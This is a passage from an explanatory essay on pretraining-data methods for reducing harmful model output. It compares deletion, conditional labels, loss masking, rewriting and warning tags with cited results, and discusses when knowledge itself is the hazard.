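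The test models had 124 million parameters and were each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of unprompted text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Deleting the worst documents gave the second-lowest toxicity. In two further tests, on leaking personal information and on badly formatted code, deletion damaged general ability more than any other method tested. Weighting each sentence by its score, so that better sentences counted for more, barely reduced the unwanted output.

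The labels have a less obvious effect on frequencies. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

This is the formula for a filtered corpus, with "good" in place of "kept". If the labels and the filter follow the same rule, an ideal model that always writes after a "good" marker has the same shifted frequencies as an ideal model trained on the filtered text. If a developer used the distress filter to label the drug accounts instead of deleting any, the model would still put the fatality rate at 2.4% after a "good" marker.

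Unlike the filtered model, the labelled model has also learned from the text marked "bad". Its fatality rate after a "bad" marker is 80 in 170, or 47%. Weighting the 2.4% rate after "good" and the 47% rate after "bad" by how often each marker occurs (83% and 17%) gives the original 10%. A developer can therefore recover the unfiltered frequencies by letting the model generate the marker. In theory, the model's confidence is also calibrated to the unfiltered corpus when it generates the marker, and to the filtered corpus when the developer imposes "good". Neither Korbak and colleagues nor the other studies of labelling and rewriting discussed below measured calibration.

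In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) used plain sentences as labels, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled most of the passages that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or above and most of those below 0.1, leaving about 65% of the corpus unchanged. When they put a non-toxic label before each test prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by an average of 61% across four models. Replacing the toxic passages with clean ones reduced it by only 17%. Without a label in the prompt, the labelled models improved much less, as one would expect of models that still reflect the original frequencies.

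Labels did less well when Prabhumoye and colleagues tested how well models recognise offensive text. With 32 examples in the prompt, the labelled models were 1.3% better than ordinary ones at detecting it, but the models trained on clean replacements were 2.5% better. Deleting whole toxic documents without replacing them reduced recognition by 8% in a model with 357 million parameters, which seems a large drop for a filter that removed only 2.5% of documents. In models with 8.3 billion parameters, labelling and replacement both improved detection by more than 11%. The scores vary so much between model sizes that none of these differences is strong evidence.

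Labels can also replace quality filters. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on a five-level scale from "low" to "high", and put the grade in front of each document. They trained two 7.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same mixture of text, one without grades and one with grades on only certain mathematics and code documents. The average score on eight tests was 43.1 without grades and 48.7 with them. This comparison doesn't test labeling against deleting poor text, so they also continued training a model on labeled mathematics documents from only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three. Including lower grades helped throughout. The model trained only on the top grade eventually got worse, probably because it repeated a small set of documents too often.

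A model can associate a label with whatever tends to accompany it in the training data. On a test of short programs, the "high" label made Cui and colleagues' model choose longer, more descriptive names for its functions. The test required particular names, so the score fell from 49.6% to 21.8%, although programs with the right name worked slightly more often than before. The score fell under every label, including "low". Only the mathematics and code documents had labels, so any label may have led the model to imitate the style of those sources.

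### Reading without imitating

In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) let a model read toxic passages without training it to write them. One version of their method uses loss masking, which Rathi and Radford also tested on medical text. The other penalises the model for giving the toxic tokens a high probability. Both train the model normally on the harmless text that follows, which it can predict better if it has understood the toxic part.

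They applied the method to the last four billion tokens of Olmo-1B's training, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit discussions that had failed a toxicity filter. They repeated each run three times. Compared with a model trained normally on the same discussions, both versions wrote less toxic text, and probes detected toxic comments more accurately in them. Adding only the harmless sentences from the discussions didn't improve detection, so the gain seems to come from including the toxic ones.

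This method preserves the model's ability to recognize the masked words better than its knowledge of how common they are. The model learns what tends to follow the words, but not how often people use them. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, with a perplexity of 17.9 on inoffensive Reddit posts, compared with 17.1 for the masked version.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors while masking or penalising the authors' names. The model trained with masking gave a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its answers were fully correct 21% of the time, compared with 28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% for the original model, so it could evidently still learn most of the facts about the authors.

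### Rewriting and warning

Maini and colleagues trained one model on only the safest text and also tested several ways of adding the unsafe material back in another form. A language model rewrote mildly or moderately harmful pages as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. It turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

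They also inserted a special warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, so that the tags made up 5% of each passage's length. When the model generates text, a search procedure can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The table shows the effect of adding each type of material in turn. As in the earlier comparison, the second column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the models trained on school mathematics. TriviaQA tests recall of facts.

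| Training text | Harmful requests answered | Average of nine general tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| Plus ethics articles | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus warning tags | about 8% | – | – |

Using the warning tags only in post-training left the figure at about 30%, so the tags seem to be needed from the start of training. The added material had a large effect, as in the earlier result where accounts of well-behaved AI changed models' behavior more than filtering did.

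Maini and colleagues intended the rewriting to preserve facts that deletion would lose. The TriviaQA scores don't show that it did, since the models trained partly on rewritten pages recalled slightly fewer facts than the model trained only on the safest text. The differences are small, though, and the test may contain few questions about sensitive subjects.

Rewriting keeps an event in the corpus but changes how people appear to talk about it. The original postcard was a souvenir, and people bought such postcards because they approved of lynching or were at least untroubled by it. A model trained only on the rewritten version could learn that lynchings happened but underestimate how widely people accepted them. The rewritten text could state how common that acceptance was, but the model would have to give that statement more weight than thousands of disapproving conversations.

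### Whether large models need filters

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, from May 2026, raises the possibility that developers could eventually stop filtering for quality. In the comparison described earlier, the unfiltered pool had 670 million tokens, and the five filtered versions kept between 2% and 50% of them. The models that eventually did better with the whole pool had at least 330 million parameters. The test text came from corpora that were themselves filtered or synthetic, so the result doesn't come just from testing on low-quality text.

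Large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. The researchers added documents with their words in random order, in amounts several times the size of the pool. The added text made the smallest model worse, but most of these mixtures eventually improved the model with 330 million parameters. In a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, "France" and "Paris" are still close together.

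The paper's explanation is that a large enough model can keep different kinds of text apart and use whatever is helpful in each. An exception at the first word of a document supports this. The model trained with shuffled documents lost its advantage there, where nothing yet shows whether the document is shuffled. A label at the start would supply that information, which may be part of why labels help.

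The paper also gives a simple theory of when a filter improves a model's answers. Suppose a share $P$ of the passages relevant to a question support the right answer, and the filter keeps the wrong passages at $K$ times the rate of the right ones. The loss on the right answer then falls by

$$-\ln\bigl(P+(1-P)K\bigr)$$

As the odds rule predicts, the filter helps when $K$ is below 1 and hurts when $K$ is above 1. If 90% of passages are right and the filter keeps wrong ones at half the rate of right ones, the loss falls by 0.05. If 99% are right, even a filter that removes every wrong passage lowers the loss by only 0.01. In a small check of four subjects, supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one.

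The result has practical limits. The researchers estimate that training on the full web pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on data from one common filter only at about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest runs. Below that scale, filtering for quality saves computation. They did not test specialised architectures or post-training, and they note that their small samples contained fewer duplicates than the full web does.

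More importantly for safety, the paper counts anything that improves prediction as a benefit. By that measure, instructions for making a weapon are useful training data if they help a model predict other chemistry. Its results suggest that raw text needn't make a large model less capable, but they don't suggest that the model would be safe to release. Developers still filter for harm. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content, other unsuitable content and personal information from the pretraining text, and outlines plans to detect individual harms more specifically.

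### When the knowledge is the hazard

Keeping and labelling text makes most sense when the developer objects to the language a model might use. A model trained on insults can produce them, but someone who wants an insult can easily write one. The case is weaker with detailed instructions for making a dangerous virus, because a single disclosure could do great harm and few people could work out the details for themselves.

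The other methods preserve information, which is a weakness when the developer wants to remove it. A labelled model has learned the dangerous text as well as the safe text, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the toxic label can be used to produce toxic output. A company that runs its own model can control which label comes first, although users may find ways around it. Anyone who downloads the model can choose the label themselves, and Wang and colleagues warn about this kind of manipulation. Their own method would be a poor fit too, since their model learned facts from the text around the hidden names. Rewriting has the same problem because it aims to preserve information. Cui and colleagues recommend labels for improving a skill and describe deletion as effective for suppressing one.

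Deletion has to be thorough to work, especially in large models. If a model can benefit from pages with the words in random order, it may also learn something from damaged or partial copies of a dangerous document. Thorough filters delete more harmless text by mistake, but a developer can partly correct for that by giving the remaining harmless pages on the same subject more weight in training. This can work for ordinary virology even if the filter removed every page of weapon instructions.

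The developer can also replace some of the deleted information without restoring the hazard. An infection's fatality rate is usually safe to publish, even when the method for making the virus more contagious is not. The developer could add a few pages that give the fatality rate, the symptoms and where to get help. If filtering has removed every account of the infection, reweighting the remaining documents can't recover this information, so the developer would have to take the rate from medical records or another source outside the filtered corpus.
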